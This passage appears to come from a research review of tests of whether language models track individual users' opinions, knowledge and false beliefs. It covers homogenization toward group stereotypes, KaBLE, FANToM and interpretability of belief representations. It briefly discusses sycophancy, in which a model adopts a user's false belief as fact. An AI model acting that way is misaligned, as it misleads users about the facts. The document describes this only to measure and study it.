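Both models answer 7 for Vesna, but only model A used evidence about her. Model B has a high default. Milan has the same profile as Vesna but answers 3. After reading about him, model A might answer 4, while model B still answers 7. An individualized user model has to predict how each person differs from the group average, moving up for Vesna and down for Milan.

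An error in the default affects everyone equally, so a tester can correct it without learning anything about individuals. Zhang and Ma did this for digital twins, using part of their human sample to estimate a constant correction for each question. The correction largely removed the errors in average trait scores but hardly changed the correlations across people.

### Pulling people toward their group

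Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, compared a model's default with its answers for particular people. Seven models answered 55 World Values Survey questions on behalf of 1,000 real respondents, under three conditions:

- **Nothing.** The model answers from its "general perspective".
- **Profile.** The model receives the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.
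- **Dialogue.** The model instead reads a conversation in which a simulated user with that profile asks for career or investment advice.

The researchers measured accuracy by correlating each respondent's 55 answers with the model's, then averaging the correlations across respondents. Like other within-person correlations, this score includes whatever accuracy the model's default answers would achieve without any information about the respondent.

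They also measured how far the models pulled people toward their group's centroid, which is the median answer to each question among people who share an attribute such as age.

*homogenization rate = share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group centroid than the person's own answers are*

The human baseline for this rate is about 50%. To get it, the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group, who is as likely to be closer to the centroid as farther away. The table gives the homogenization rates averaged over the six attributes and the dialogue accuracies averaged over the two topics:

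| Model | Accuracy, nothing | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue | Homogenized, profile | Homogenized, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
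| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these gains came from replacing individuals with a group prototype.

A model could also get a high homogenization rate by giving everyone moderate answers, which are close to any group's centroid. To check for this, the researchers ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels among the respondents 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. For five models, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled rates on all six attributes. Of the two smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B reached that threshold on only one attribute and Qwen2.5-7B on three.

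For the five models that passed throughout, the real rate was on average 4.7 to 8.1 standard deviations above the shuffled rates. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it could still be small. For example, if shuffling lowered the rate only from 81% to 76%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the real rate would be 5 standard deviations higher, but most of the homogenization would still come from moderate answers that suit any group.

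### The best guess from a profile

The main objection to Zhong and colleagues' conclusion is that a model can't neglect evidence about the individual when it is given only a demographic profile. Its best guess is the typical answer of people with that profile. If a model knew those typical answers perfectly, its answers would be at or near the centroid for everyone, so its homogenization rate would approach 100%. It would also pass the permutation test. GPT-5.1's rate of 80.8% is therefore compatible with using the profile well.

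The human baseline is the right standard for simulating a realistic population of respondents. Simulated respondents should vary as much as real people do, so a model that makes them too similar has failed. But when the task is to predict one person's answer, using the answer of a random member of the same group gives twice the average squared error of using the group's mean.

Good guessing is a less plausible explanation for Qwen2.5-7B, which still homogenized 69.4% of respondents even though the profile lowered its accuracy. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are not simply optimizing for accuracy. The result does show that Qwen2.5-7B used the profile badly, but half of its permutation tests failed, so its closeness to the centroids may have little to do with the groups. If the profile moved its answers toward the middle of every scale, they could get closer to the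 centroids while losing the differences between questions that count toward accuracy.

A low homogenization rate isn't evidence of individual modeling either. Suppose that on two questions the centroid is 5 and 5, and a person answers 8 and 4, which is 3.2 from the centroid:

| Model's answers | Distance from centroid | Distance from person | Homogenized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 1.4 | 2.8 | Yes |
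| 9 and 4 | 4.1 | 1.0 | No |
| 2 and 9 | 5.0 | 7.8 | No |

The answers 9 and 4 are nearly right and the answers 2 and 9 are badly wrong, but neither pair counts as homogenized. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest homogenization rate of all the models, and Zhong and colleagues attribute its pattern to random noise.

### Dialogues without evidence about the person

All seven models homogenized fewer people when given a dialogue than when given a profile. Zhong and colleagues suggest that individual details in the conversation override the stereotype. However, GPT-5 wrote the simulated users' messages from the demographic profiles alone. In one conversation, a simulated 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short courses would raise his pay fastest. GPT-5 invented any details that were not in the profile, so they are not evidence of the real respondent's values.

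The accuracy scores fit this objection. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B were all less accurate with dialogue than with a profile or with no information. Dialogue moved their answers away from the group's but no closer to the person's.

The researchers also gave the model different instructions, telling it to tailor its answers to the user's situation when it had a profile and to adopt the user's perspective when it had dialogue. In the career conversations, GPT-5.1 homogenized 80.5% of people after three turns, compared with 23.6% after all five. The researchers suggest that the amount of individual content has to reach a threshold before the model homogenizes less. Since GPT-5 had invented that content, a change in how GPT-5.1 approached the task is at least as likely.

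Real conversations contain evidence about individuals. In tests with 80 conversations from the PRISM dataset, three of the four models gave answers significantly farther from the group centroids than they did with a profile. But the researchers measured only the distance from the centroids, so the answers may not have moved closer to the users' own values.

In a small experiment with GPT-5.1, Zhong and colleagues added evidence about each respondent to the profile, using short statements derived from their survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the statements acted as extra demographic cues. The statements might instead have corrected GPT-5.1's mistakes about values that most people share, which would bring its answers closer to both the centroid and the person. Measuring accuracy on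 questions that the statements didn't cover would help distinguish these explanations.

To show that a model makes too little use of evidence about an individual, a tester has to provide relevant evidence and find that it changes the model's predictions too little. The tester keeps the profile fixed, adds some of the person's real answers and asks the model to predict the others. For each of those, the real remainder is the person's answer minus the average for people with the same profile, and the tester compares it with the model's remainder.

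Kelley's formula implies that weak evidence about a person should change a prediction only a little. If the evidence explains less than half of the variation within a group, the best predictions are typically closer to the group average than to people's real answers. In the mega-study, Peng and colleagues found that the answers of fully informed twins differed from those of demographics-only personas by an average of 13% of the scale, and from those of the real people by 25%. They interpret this as stereotyping, but good predictions from weakly relevant evidence could produce the same pattern.

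### Agreement between models

When a person's own answers are unavailable, agreement between models is not enough to show that they have modeled that person accurately, because models can agree without any information about the person. With no information about a user, the defaults of the seven models in Zhong and colleagues' study correlated at 0.59 to 0.93. This is probably partly because the models have similar training data and partly because nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others.

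Models can also make the same mistakes about people, so a tester who compares them only with one another may mistake agreement for accuracy. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), six models simulated 391 British participants who reconsidered their views after reading Reddit comments. All six models took neutral positions too often, and changed their views more often but by smaller amounts than the participants did. All eight models in Rennard and Xypolopoulos's survey experiment tended to base their answers on only one of a persona's attributes.

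Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separated agreement about groups from agreement about individuals. They tested open models from ten providers, before and after post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model chose between two synthetic applicants for a job. For one applicant, the researchers kept the qualifications the same and varied the name and graduation year to suggest different races, genders and ages. They then calculated two correlations for each pair of models:

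- **Bias correlation** compares how the two models' choices changed with the demographic signals.
- **Residual correlation** compares how often the two models chose each applicant, averaged over all eight demographic versions.

All ten post-trained models favored younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. But post-training raised the bias correlation by 0.09 on average and the residual correlation by 0.38, so most of the new agreement was about individual applicants, regardless of their apparent group.

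Bone and colleagues think this agreement probably comes from the applicants' qualifications. The match between an applicant's qualifications and the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% afterward, while demographics explained about 1.5% both times. This is plausible, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and the models might also share a preference for certain schools or job titles. Because the applicants are synthetic, nobody can check whether the ones the models preferred would have done the job better.

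After post-training, the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models chose less than half the time rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. If the models are right about these applicants, employers are avoiding bad hires, but if the models share a mistake, the same people will be rejected wherever they apply.

Olmo 3, one of the ten models, has public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, raised its bias against older applicants from 5 to 10 percentage points. This stage also increased the effect of qualifications on its choices more than any other stage did. If developers fine-tune on similar examples, their models could therefore agree more often, both because they respond to the same qualifications and because they share the same bias.

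### What agreement can and cannot show

Suppose two models' remainders consist of the truth about each person, a mistake that both models share, and noise of their own. The percentages in this invented example are shares of the variance:

| Source of agreement | Truth | Shared mistake | Own noise | Correlation between models | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
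| Mostly a shared mistake | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The two pairs of models agree equally well, so a tester can't identify which pair has understood the person from agreement alone, but can do so by comparing both models in each pair with the person's own answers. If two models have only the truth in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their correlations with the truth. That product is 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.70 for one pair but only 0.10 for the other, so the models in the second pair must share something besides the truth.

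A sharper test of whether models agree because they understand the same person has three steps:

1. Subtract each model's default and group shift from its answer, leaving the remainder for the person.
2. Correlate the remainders of different models across people.
3. Correlate each model's remainders with the real ones, calculated from the people's own answers.

If the models' remainders agree with one another and with the remainders in people's own answers, the models are picking up something true about individuals. If they agree only with one another, the models may share a mistake or may have picked up something that people's own answers don't measure.

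### The closest existing tests

No published study seems to have run the full test. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) came closest. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro read two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian adults and rated their Big Five personality traits. The study compared the two models' ratings with each other and with the participants' self-report questionnaires, controlling for sex and age. But correlations across people don't measure a model's default.

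The correlations with self-reports in this table include the researchers' correction for measurement error in the questionnaire. The last column is the product of the two preceding ones, which is the agreement to expect if the models shared nothing except the self-reported trait:

| Trait | Agreement between models | Gemini and self-report | GPT-4o and self-report | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
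| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Neuroticism | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Openness | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The models agreed with each other far more than their weak match with self-reports can explain. A tester who used their agreement about extraversion to judge their accuracy would have greatly overestimated it.

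It is less clear what else the models shared. Both were given the same posts, so their agreement may reflect how sociable someone appears on Facebook, which is a real fact about that person. It may also reflect shared assumptions about people who write in a certain way. Controlling for sex and age does not remove other group differences, such as education and social class. Ratings by friends would help show whether the models detected something the questionnaire missed. Both models are also now old, and the questionnaire had only two items per trait.

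Averaging several models' scores removes only the errors the models don't share. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) found that the average score from seven models matched self-reports better than individual models' scores did. In Marengo and colleagues' study, averaging the two models hardly helped. For extraversion, the correlation before correcting for measurement error was 0.21 for Gemini, 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for their average.

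A study can remove the effect of group membership more completely by comparing each person with themselves over time. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 people recorded a one-minute diary every day for about two weeks. Six models rated each entry for signs of psychological problems, such as negative mood or withdrawal from others. From day to day, the average ratings correlated at 0.28 with the participants' own reports.

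A person's race or social class doesn't change from one day to the next, so neither a default nor a category prior can explain this result. The models must have used what the person said that day. But they rated each diary entry on its own, so they didn't need a lasting picture of its author. For example, an entry about a bitter argument suggests a bad day no matter who recorded it.

A tester could run the full test on Peng and colleagues' public data, without new interviews. The data include the participants' demographics, hundreds of earlier answers and their responses to the new studies. The tester could ask several current models the new questions with no information about the participant, with the 14 demographic attributes and with the full record, and then compare the models' remainders with one another and with the participants' own.

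## Testing whether a model tracks what the user knows and falsely believes

Opinions vary with age, class and religion, so a group average predicts them to some degree. It hardly predicts what someone believes about a particular event. Two retired teachers from the same town may disagree about whether their morning train leaves at 9:10 or 9:40 because only one has seen the new timetable. If the train leaves at 9:10, a model can't infer the mistaken teacher's belief from the correct time either. It has to use something that teacher said or saw, which makes false beliefs the hardest case for a model that relies on stereotypes.

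Widespread misconceptions are poor tests of whether a model tracks what a particular user believes. A model could predict from someone's apparent education that they think antibiotics cure colds, so a tester should choose false beliefs unrelated to the person's group.

### The false-belief task with the user as the believer

Psychologists use the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, to test whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a bag. Anna should look in the drawer, because she still believes the keys are there. In the control version, Anna watches Ben move the keys, so she should look in the bag. The stories in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) also vary which location the text mentions first and last, so a model can't pass by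 always naming the last one mentioned. In an earlier study with the same stories, people answered the false-belief version correctly 83% of the time.

In a conversational version, the user takes Anna's place. Suppose a user tells a travel assistant that they checked their train's departure time on the station poster a month ago. The assistant can see the live timetable, where the departure changed from 9:40 to 9:10 last week. The tester asks the assistant when the user expects the train to leave, and the right answer is 9:40.

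The user never stated that belief, so the model has to derive it from what the user saw. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) distinguishes derived beliefs like this one from asserted beliefs, which the text states. Asserted beliefs are an easier test because the model can copy the answer from the user's message.

*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) adopts two criteria from psychology for a valid test. The right answer must differ from the one the model would give based on its own information, and no simpler process should be able to produce it. Tests can easily violate the first criterion because a language model usually reads the whole story, including the parts a character missed.

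The classic false-belief stories no longer separate good models from bad ones. In *CogToM* (2026), Tong, Yue and colleagues tested 22 models up to GPT-5.1 and found that average accuracy on the kinds of questions used in older benchmarks clustered between 90% and 100%. Models may also recognize the test. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), some models remarked in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test. Reasoning models passed most of the study's altered stories but failed two variants, so new scenarios are a better test than old ones with the names changed.

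### Four responses to a false belief

Suppose the user states outright that the train leaves at 9:40. A model can respond in four ways:

| Response | Example | What it shows about the user's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Reports it | "You think it leaves at 9:40." | The model can retrieve it |
| Corrects it | "It leaves at 9:10." | Nothing, unless the reply mentions the mistake |
| Adopts it | "It leaves at 9:40." | The model treats it as a fact |
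| Denies it | "You don't think it leaves at 9:40." | The model replaces it with its own information |

A helpful reply to someone with a train to catch would both state what the person believes and correct it: "You're expecting 9:40, but it now leaves at 9:10." A tester should therefore score the two separately and not count a correction as a failure.

Adopting the belief is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Sycophancy can look like belief tracking, because a model that accepts whatever the user claims will also answer "yes" when the user asks, "Do I believe that?" The tester therefore needs to ask about the facts as well. A model that separates the user's belief from the facts will answer 9:40 to "When do I think it leaves?" and 9:10 to "When does it leave?" Samanta and colleagues found leniency toward users in BayesBench, so the tester can't assume that a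 model's answer about the facts is independent of who is asking.

### The gap between "I believe" and "Mary believes"

The best-known test of asserted beliefs is KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. A person can believe something false but can't know it, so if the train doesn't leave at 9:40, "Mary knows that the train leaves at 9:40" is false, but "Mary believes that the train leaves at 9:40" may still be true. One KaBLE task gives a model a statement of the form "I believe that X" and asks, "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. Another task attributes the belief to someone else, such as Mary.

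Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, found that models confirmed false beliefs 54.4% of the time in the first person and 80.7% in the third. The later journal version covers 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about that version, the drop from true to false beliefs was:

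| Models | First person ("I believe") | Third person ("Mary believes") |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost stopped making this mistake about Mary, which shows they could attribute a false belief to someone, but they still made it about the user. This is direct evidence that a model's performance on people described in a prompt may not carry over to its own user.

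Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that one of KaBLE's creators thinks models lack a good mental model of their users. The models may instead misread the question. Developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, and a false claim in the first person looks like one.

### Has the gap closed?

The gap has nearly closed for some open models and remains very large for others. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, reran the first-person task on ten open models in August 2026. The last column shows what happened when they added an instruction that the job was not to check facts but to answer the question about the user's belief:

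| Model | True beliefs confirmed | False beliefs confirmed | False beliefs, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

One of the newest models had the worst result in the table, so the problem does not steadily shrink with each generation. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models, and it is unknown whether the gap persists in the strongest commercial chatbots.

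The effect of the instruction suggests that most failures come from confusion about the task, and the models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Models confirmed only 25.1% of false beliefs when they checked in their reasoning whether the claim was true, compared with 75.8% when they did not. Requiring models to check facts also made them less accurate, which is better evidence that checking causes errors than the correlation in their reasoning.

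The results also depend on how the user states the belief, so a test that uses only one verb could give a misleading result. On average, models confirmed true claims 50 percentage points more often than false ones after "I vaguely remember that", and 28 points more often after "I believe that". After "I seriously doubt that", the gap reversed to 14 points in favor of false claims. This reversal is what we would expect if the models were fact-checking, because doubting a false claim is correct.

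Since the right answer is always "yes", the instruction may have raised scores partly by making models more likely to agree. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the answer options, which rules out a preference for option A but not for "yes". Some questions should ask about beliefs the user never expressed, so that a model that always answers "yes" gets them wrong.

Even a perfect score on this task would be weak evidence of an individualized user model, because the task only requires repeating what the user just said. The large gap still matters in practice. For example, if a patient says she believes she is being followed, a therapist's note-taking assistant would make a serious mistake by recording that she does not believe this just because it is false.

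### Keeping track of who was present

To work out what someone believes, a model must keep track of who received which information. FANToM, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, tests this with small talk in which people leave and return. If Elena is out of the room when Collin describes his family's New Year tradition, the model should not assume she knows about it. Several questions test this, covering what Elena believes, who could answer a question about the tradition, and who has access to the information. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers all of these questions correctly.

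The best model in 2023, GPT-4, had a strict score of 12.3, compared with 87.5 for people. The post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a rerun of a fifth of the benchmark with newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. The rerun used a language model to grade the answers instead of the original scoring rules, which could explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

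The newer models did better at choosing between two descriptions of a belief than at listing everyone who knew something. In some errors, they overestimated what a person knew. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as having heard a story that Josue told before Nathaniel arrived. In others, they underestimated it, as when GPT-5.5 left someone off a list because that person had never explicitly confirmed what they had heard. A few answers marked wrong were defensible. In one conversation, Collin greets a newcomer, Nina, as if she were Elena, so it is unclear what he thinks she knows.

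*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on simulated households in which two agents move objects and send each other messages. The model reads everything that happens, then reports where each agent thinks each object is.

| Model | Actual facts | Beliefs that match the facts | Agent doesn't know | Outdated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
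| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 92% | 99% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 91% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 96% | 80% | 46% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 93% | 54% | 52% | 9% |

Reporting outdated beliefs is the false-belief task in a new setting. Gemini nearly always reported them correctly, while Claude got about a third of them wrong despite reporting the facts almost perfectly. The Qwen models ran with reasoning turned off, so their results are not directly comparable with the others.

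Overall accuracy can hide this failure. Yin and colleagues also used a scheduling task in which private messages leave some people with outdated calendars. Copying the real calendars for everyone got 98.5% of the entries right, but none of the outdated ones. Testers should therefore report accuracy on false beliefs separately.

Describing agents' beliefs correctly did not guarantee good plans either. In one comparison, Claude described all 455 of the agents' calendar beliefs correctly but proposed the best schedule given those beliefs only 67.9% of the time. A good plan is also weak evidence that a model tracks beliefs, because in 466 of 485 cases a single schedule based on the real calendars was best for everyone, whatever they believed. In the other 19 cases, where a person's beliefs called for a different plan, Gemini found the best one every time, and Claude and GPT found it 10 times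 each.

### Remembering what someone used to believe

To explain a student's mistake, a tutor needs to remember what the student thought before the correction. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests whether language models can keep track of such earlier beliefs in conversations between two simulated people. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns from the manager that it requires 24 hours' notice. The model has to answer what Alex believed before, what Alex believes now and when the belief changed.

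| Question | Average of six models | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it changed | 67.5% | 76.1% | 47.2% |
| Current belief | 63.9% | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| False belief | 44.7% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Belief before the change | 27.7% | 40.9% | 12.1% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. On questions about earlier beliefs, the models' average was barely above that, and Llama 3.1 8B scored far below it. A model that had forgotten the earlier belief would also score about 25%, so Llama was favoring a wrong option. It was most likely choosing the new belief, which is one of the wrong options in the restaurant example about Alex.

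Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to recency bias and to interference from the newer belief. They did not test people on the same questions, so some of the difficulty may come from the questions, which language models generated and filtered. Five of the six models also dated from 2024, and the largest open one did best.

Newer models don't all favor recent information. On Yin and colleagues' household task, Claude made mistakes on 35.7% of the beliefs that should have stayed the same and 7.6% of those that should have changed, while GPT-6.1 Sol made mistakes on 4.4% and 15.9%, respectively. The task tests only current beliefs, so it doesn't show whether these models could recall the earlier ones.

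### What the user already knows

A model that tracks its user should also avoid explaining things the user knows and relying on things the user doesn't know. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates this with a simulated learner. The simulator breaks a topic into concepts, records which ones depend on others, and gives the learner a level of understanding for each. A good explanation raises that level by one step, but only if the learner understands the prerequisites and the reply doesn't contain too much at once.

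One score, delivery calibration, combines two shares:

*precision = concepts explained that the learner absorbed / all concepts explained*

*recall = concepts explained that the learner absorbed / all concepts the learner was ready for*

*delivery calibration = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Suppose a reply explains five concepts. The learner absorbs three, already knew one and lacks the background for the fifth. If the learner was ready for four concepts in total, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. Leaving out the concept the learner already knew would raise the score to 0.75, so the measure penalizes repetition.

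Lee and colleagues compared the simulator with 705 conversations between real people and chatbots. When people in a knowledge group clearly rated one assistant above another, the simulator ranked the two in the same order 73% to 74% of the time. Among nine models, DeepSeek V4 produced the largest gains for novices, while Gemini 3.1 Pro worked best for advanced users.

That difference could arise even if neither model adapts to its user, because a model that explains everything simply would do well with novices and one that always writes dense answers would do well with experts. To detect adaptation, a tester has to compare the same model's replies to users who have shown different knowledge.

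A model can also appear to track what a user has learned because explanatory texts usually define a term once and then use it freely, a pattern the model can follow without representing what the reader knows. Tong and colleagues raise this concern about their own task on readers' knowledge, where models averaged more than 70%. Repetition is also hard to interpret. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), when users had clarified what they wanted, the share of repeated content in replies rose to 77.4% by the twelfth turn, partly because the models had already covered most of the relevant points. The tester should check whether the model skips a definition when the user has used the term correctly but the model has never explained it.

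A user can be told something without accepting it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that had proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches. The user accepted the proposal in one version of the history and ignored it in the other. When a sales pitch arrived weeks later, the correct response was to decline it if the user had accepted the arrangement, and otherwise to ask the user.

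Four small commercial and open models, with several memory systems, got both cases right in at most 23% of pairs. Choosing between acting and asking by coin flip would get both right in 25%, so these scores are no evidence that the assistants distinguished acceptance from silence. Access to the full conversation history didn't solve the problem. Listing the proposals and noting whether the user had accepted each one raised the score to 34% for Qwen and 41% for DeepSeek, which suggests these models could use the distinction better than they could extract it from the conversation.

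### A test with matched users

A tester can turn the train example into a small test with three users. Rosa and Irma are both 70-year-old retired cleaners, and Kai is a 28-year-old engineer. Each mentions their age and job early in the conversation but not their name. Rosa and Kai say they think the train leaves at 9:40, while Irma says she thinks it leaves at 9:10, which is correct. After several messages about other things, the tester asks the model in each conversation when the user thinks the train leaves and, in a separate copy of the conversation, when it actually leaves.

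Different strategies give different answers:

| What the model does | Rosa's belief | Irma's belief | Kai's belief | Actual departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks each user's belief | 9:40 | 9:10 | 9:40 | 9:10 for all |
| Assumes older users are out of date | 9:40 | 9:40 | 9:10 | 9:10 for all |
| Reports its own information | 9:10 | 9:10 | 9:10 | 9:10 for all |
| Adopts what the user believes | 9:40 | 9:10 | 9:40 | Whatever the user believes |

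A model that tracks beliefs should give different answers for Rosa and Irma, who have the same demographics but different beliefs, and matching answers for Rosa and Kai, who share a belief but differ in demographics. A stereotype can be right about any one person by luck, so the tester needs many such sets, with the true and false beliefs swapped between demographic groups in half of them.

The test is harder if the users don't state their beliefs. Rosa and Kai could mention the old poster, and Irma an alert she received yesterday, so that the model has to infer what each of them believes. The tester can also let Rosa discover the change and then ask the model what she used to think, or show the model the finished conversation as a transcript about someone else. If the model succeeds only with the transcript, it has the same first-person problem that KaBLE revealed.

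A practical request shows whether the model uses the belief. If all three users ask when to order a taxi, the model should plan for the 9:10 train every time, but point out the change only to Rosa and Kai, since Irma doesn't need the warning. A model that warns everyone may be acting sensibly, but its answers don't show that it distinguished between them.

To test whether a model tracks what users know, the tester can vary their apparent education separately from the understanding they show. One user says she left school at 16 and correctly explains why a rare disease produces many false positives. Another has the same schooling and asks what a false positive is. A third has a doctorate and asks the same question. All three then ask for help interpreting a screening result. If the model bases its explanation on what users have shown they know, the second and third users should get similar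 explanations and the first should get a more advanced one. If it gives the simplest explanation to both users who left school early, it is relying on their education.

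## How models keep track of beliefs internally

A model that gives the right answer about each user's belief could have reached it in several ways. Researchers have begun to trace how open models arrive at answers about beliefs, almost always using short stories about fictional characters instead of conversations with users.

### Early evidence from probes and steering

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral 7B stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. The statement might be "The milk pitcher contains oat milk."

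The researchers trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the units in the attention part of each layer. One set was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor believed it. The probes could predict whether the statement was true from many of the heads. They could not predict Noor's belief from most heads, but they were right more than 80% of the time on a small group in the middle layers.

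The team then steered the best heads toward "Noor believes this, but it is false". The table shows accuracy before and after steering:

| Model | Noor saw the swap | Noor missed the swap | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |

Steering along random directions had almost no effect. The last column matters most, because a model that always assumes Noor missed the swap would do well on one version and badly on the other. Mistral improved on that measure but DeepSeek did not, so steering may only have pushed DeepSeek toward the outdated answer. Neither result shows how a model works out what Noor believes.

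### Looking up a belief in a two-character story

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama 3 70B keeps track of characters' beliefs, layer by layer. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to identify what Carla believes the cup contains.

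The model relies on ordering IDs, patterns in the activations that mark whether a character, object or drink came first or second in the story. It finds the answer in four steps:

1. **Labeling (layers 20–34).** The activations at "Bob" and "bottle" carry the labels "first character" and "first object". Those at "Carla" and "cup" carry "second character" and "second object".
2. **Binding (layers 33–38).** The model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", where they sit beside the label "second drink".
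3. **Finding the right drink's label (around layer 34).** The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model also copies their labels to the end of the prompt. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
4. **Finding the word (layers 52–56).** Attention uses "second drink" to locate "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these lookups a lookback. It works like finding a library book by its call number, which appears both on the book and in the catalog. The model processes the story before the question, so storing labeled information helps it answer whichever question follows.

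The most convincing evidence is a patching experiment with a surprising result. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied activations at the end of the prompt from this story into the original one:

| Layer copied | New answer | What the activations carried |
|---|---|---|
| Between 34 and 52 | Beer | "First drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The word "tea" |

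"Beer" is the wrong answer for the original story and doesn't appear in the second one. But the lookup predicts it, because tea is the first drink in the second story and beer is the first in the original. If the middle layers had already carried the word itself, the answer would have been "tea".

The story can also specify who sees whom. If Carla can see Bob, the correct answer to what she believes the bottle contains is "beer"; otherwise, it is "unknown". In layers 10 to 23, the model marks the sentence about visibility. In layers 24 to 31, later positions in the text use that mark to retrieve information about the person Carla observed. Because the story has only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what information is retrieved, but the results are consistent with it being Bob's label.

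Each experiment used 80 stories with the same structure, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its failures. The stories also don't test false beliefs, since Carla just doesn't know about Bob's drink. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalizes to BigToM, the dataset with the story about Noor, which does include false beliefs.

### Choosing between the belief and the facts

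When a belief is false, the text contains two values for the same thing, and the answer depends on which one the model uses. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* studied this with prompts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers found one small set of directions, called a value slot, that controls the color in the answer. Another set, called a router, acts at the end of the question and selects whether the answer gives Anna's belief or the real color. Deleting the belief router from OLMo 2 7B's activations lowered its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, while deleting random directions had almost no effect.

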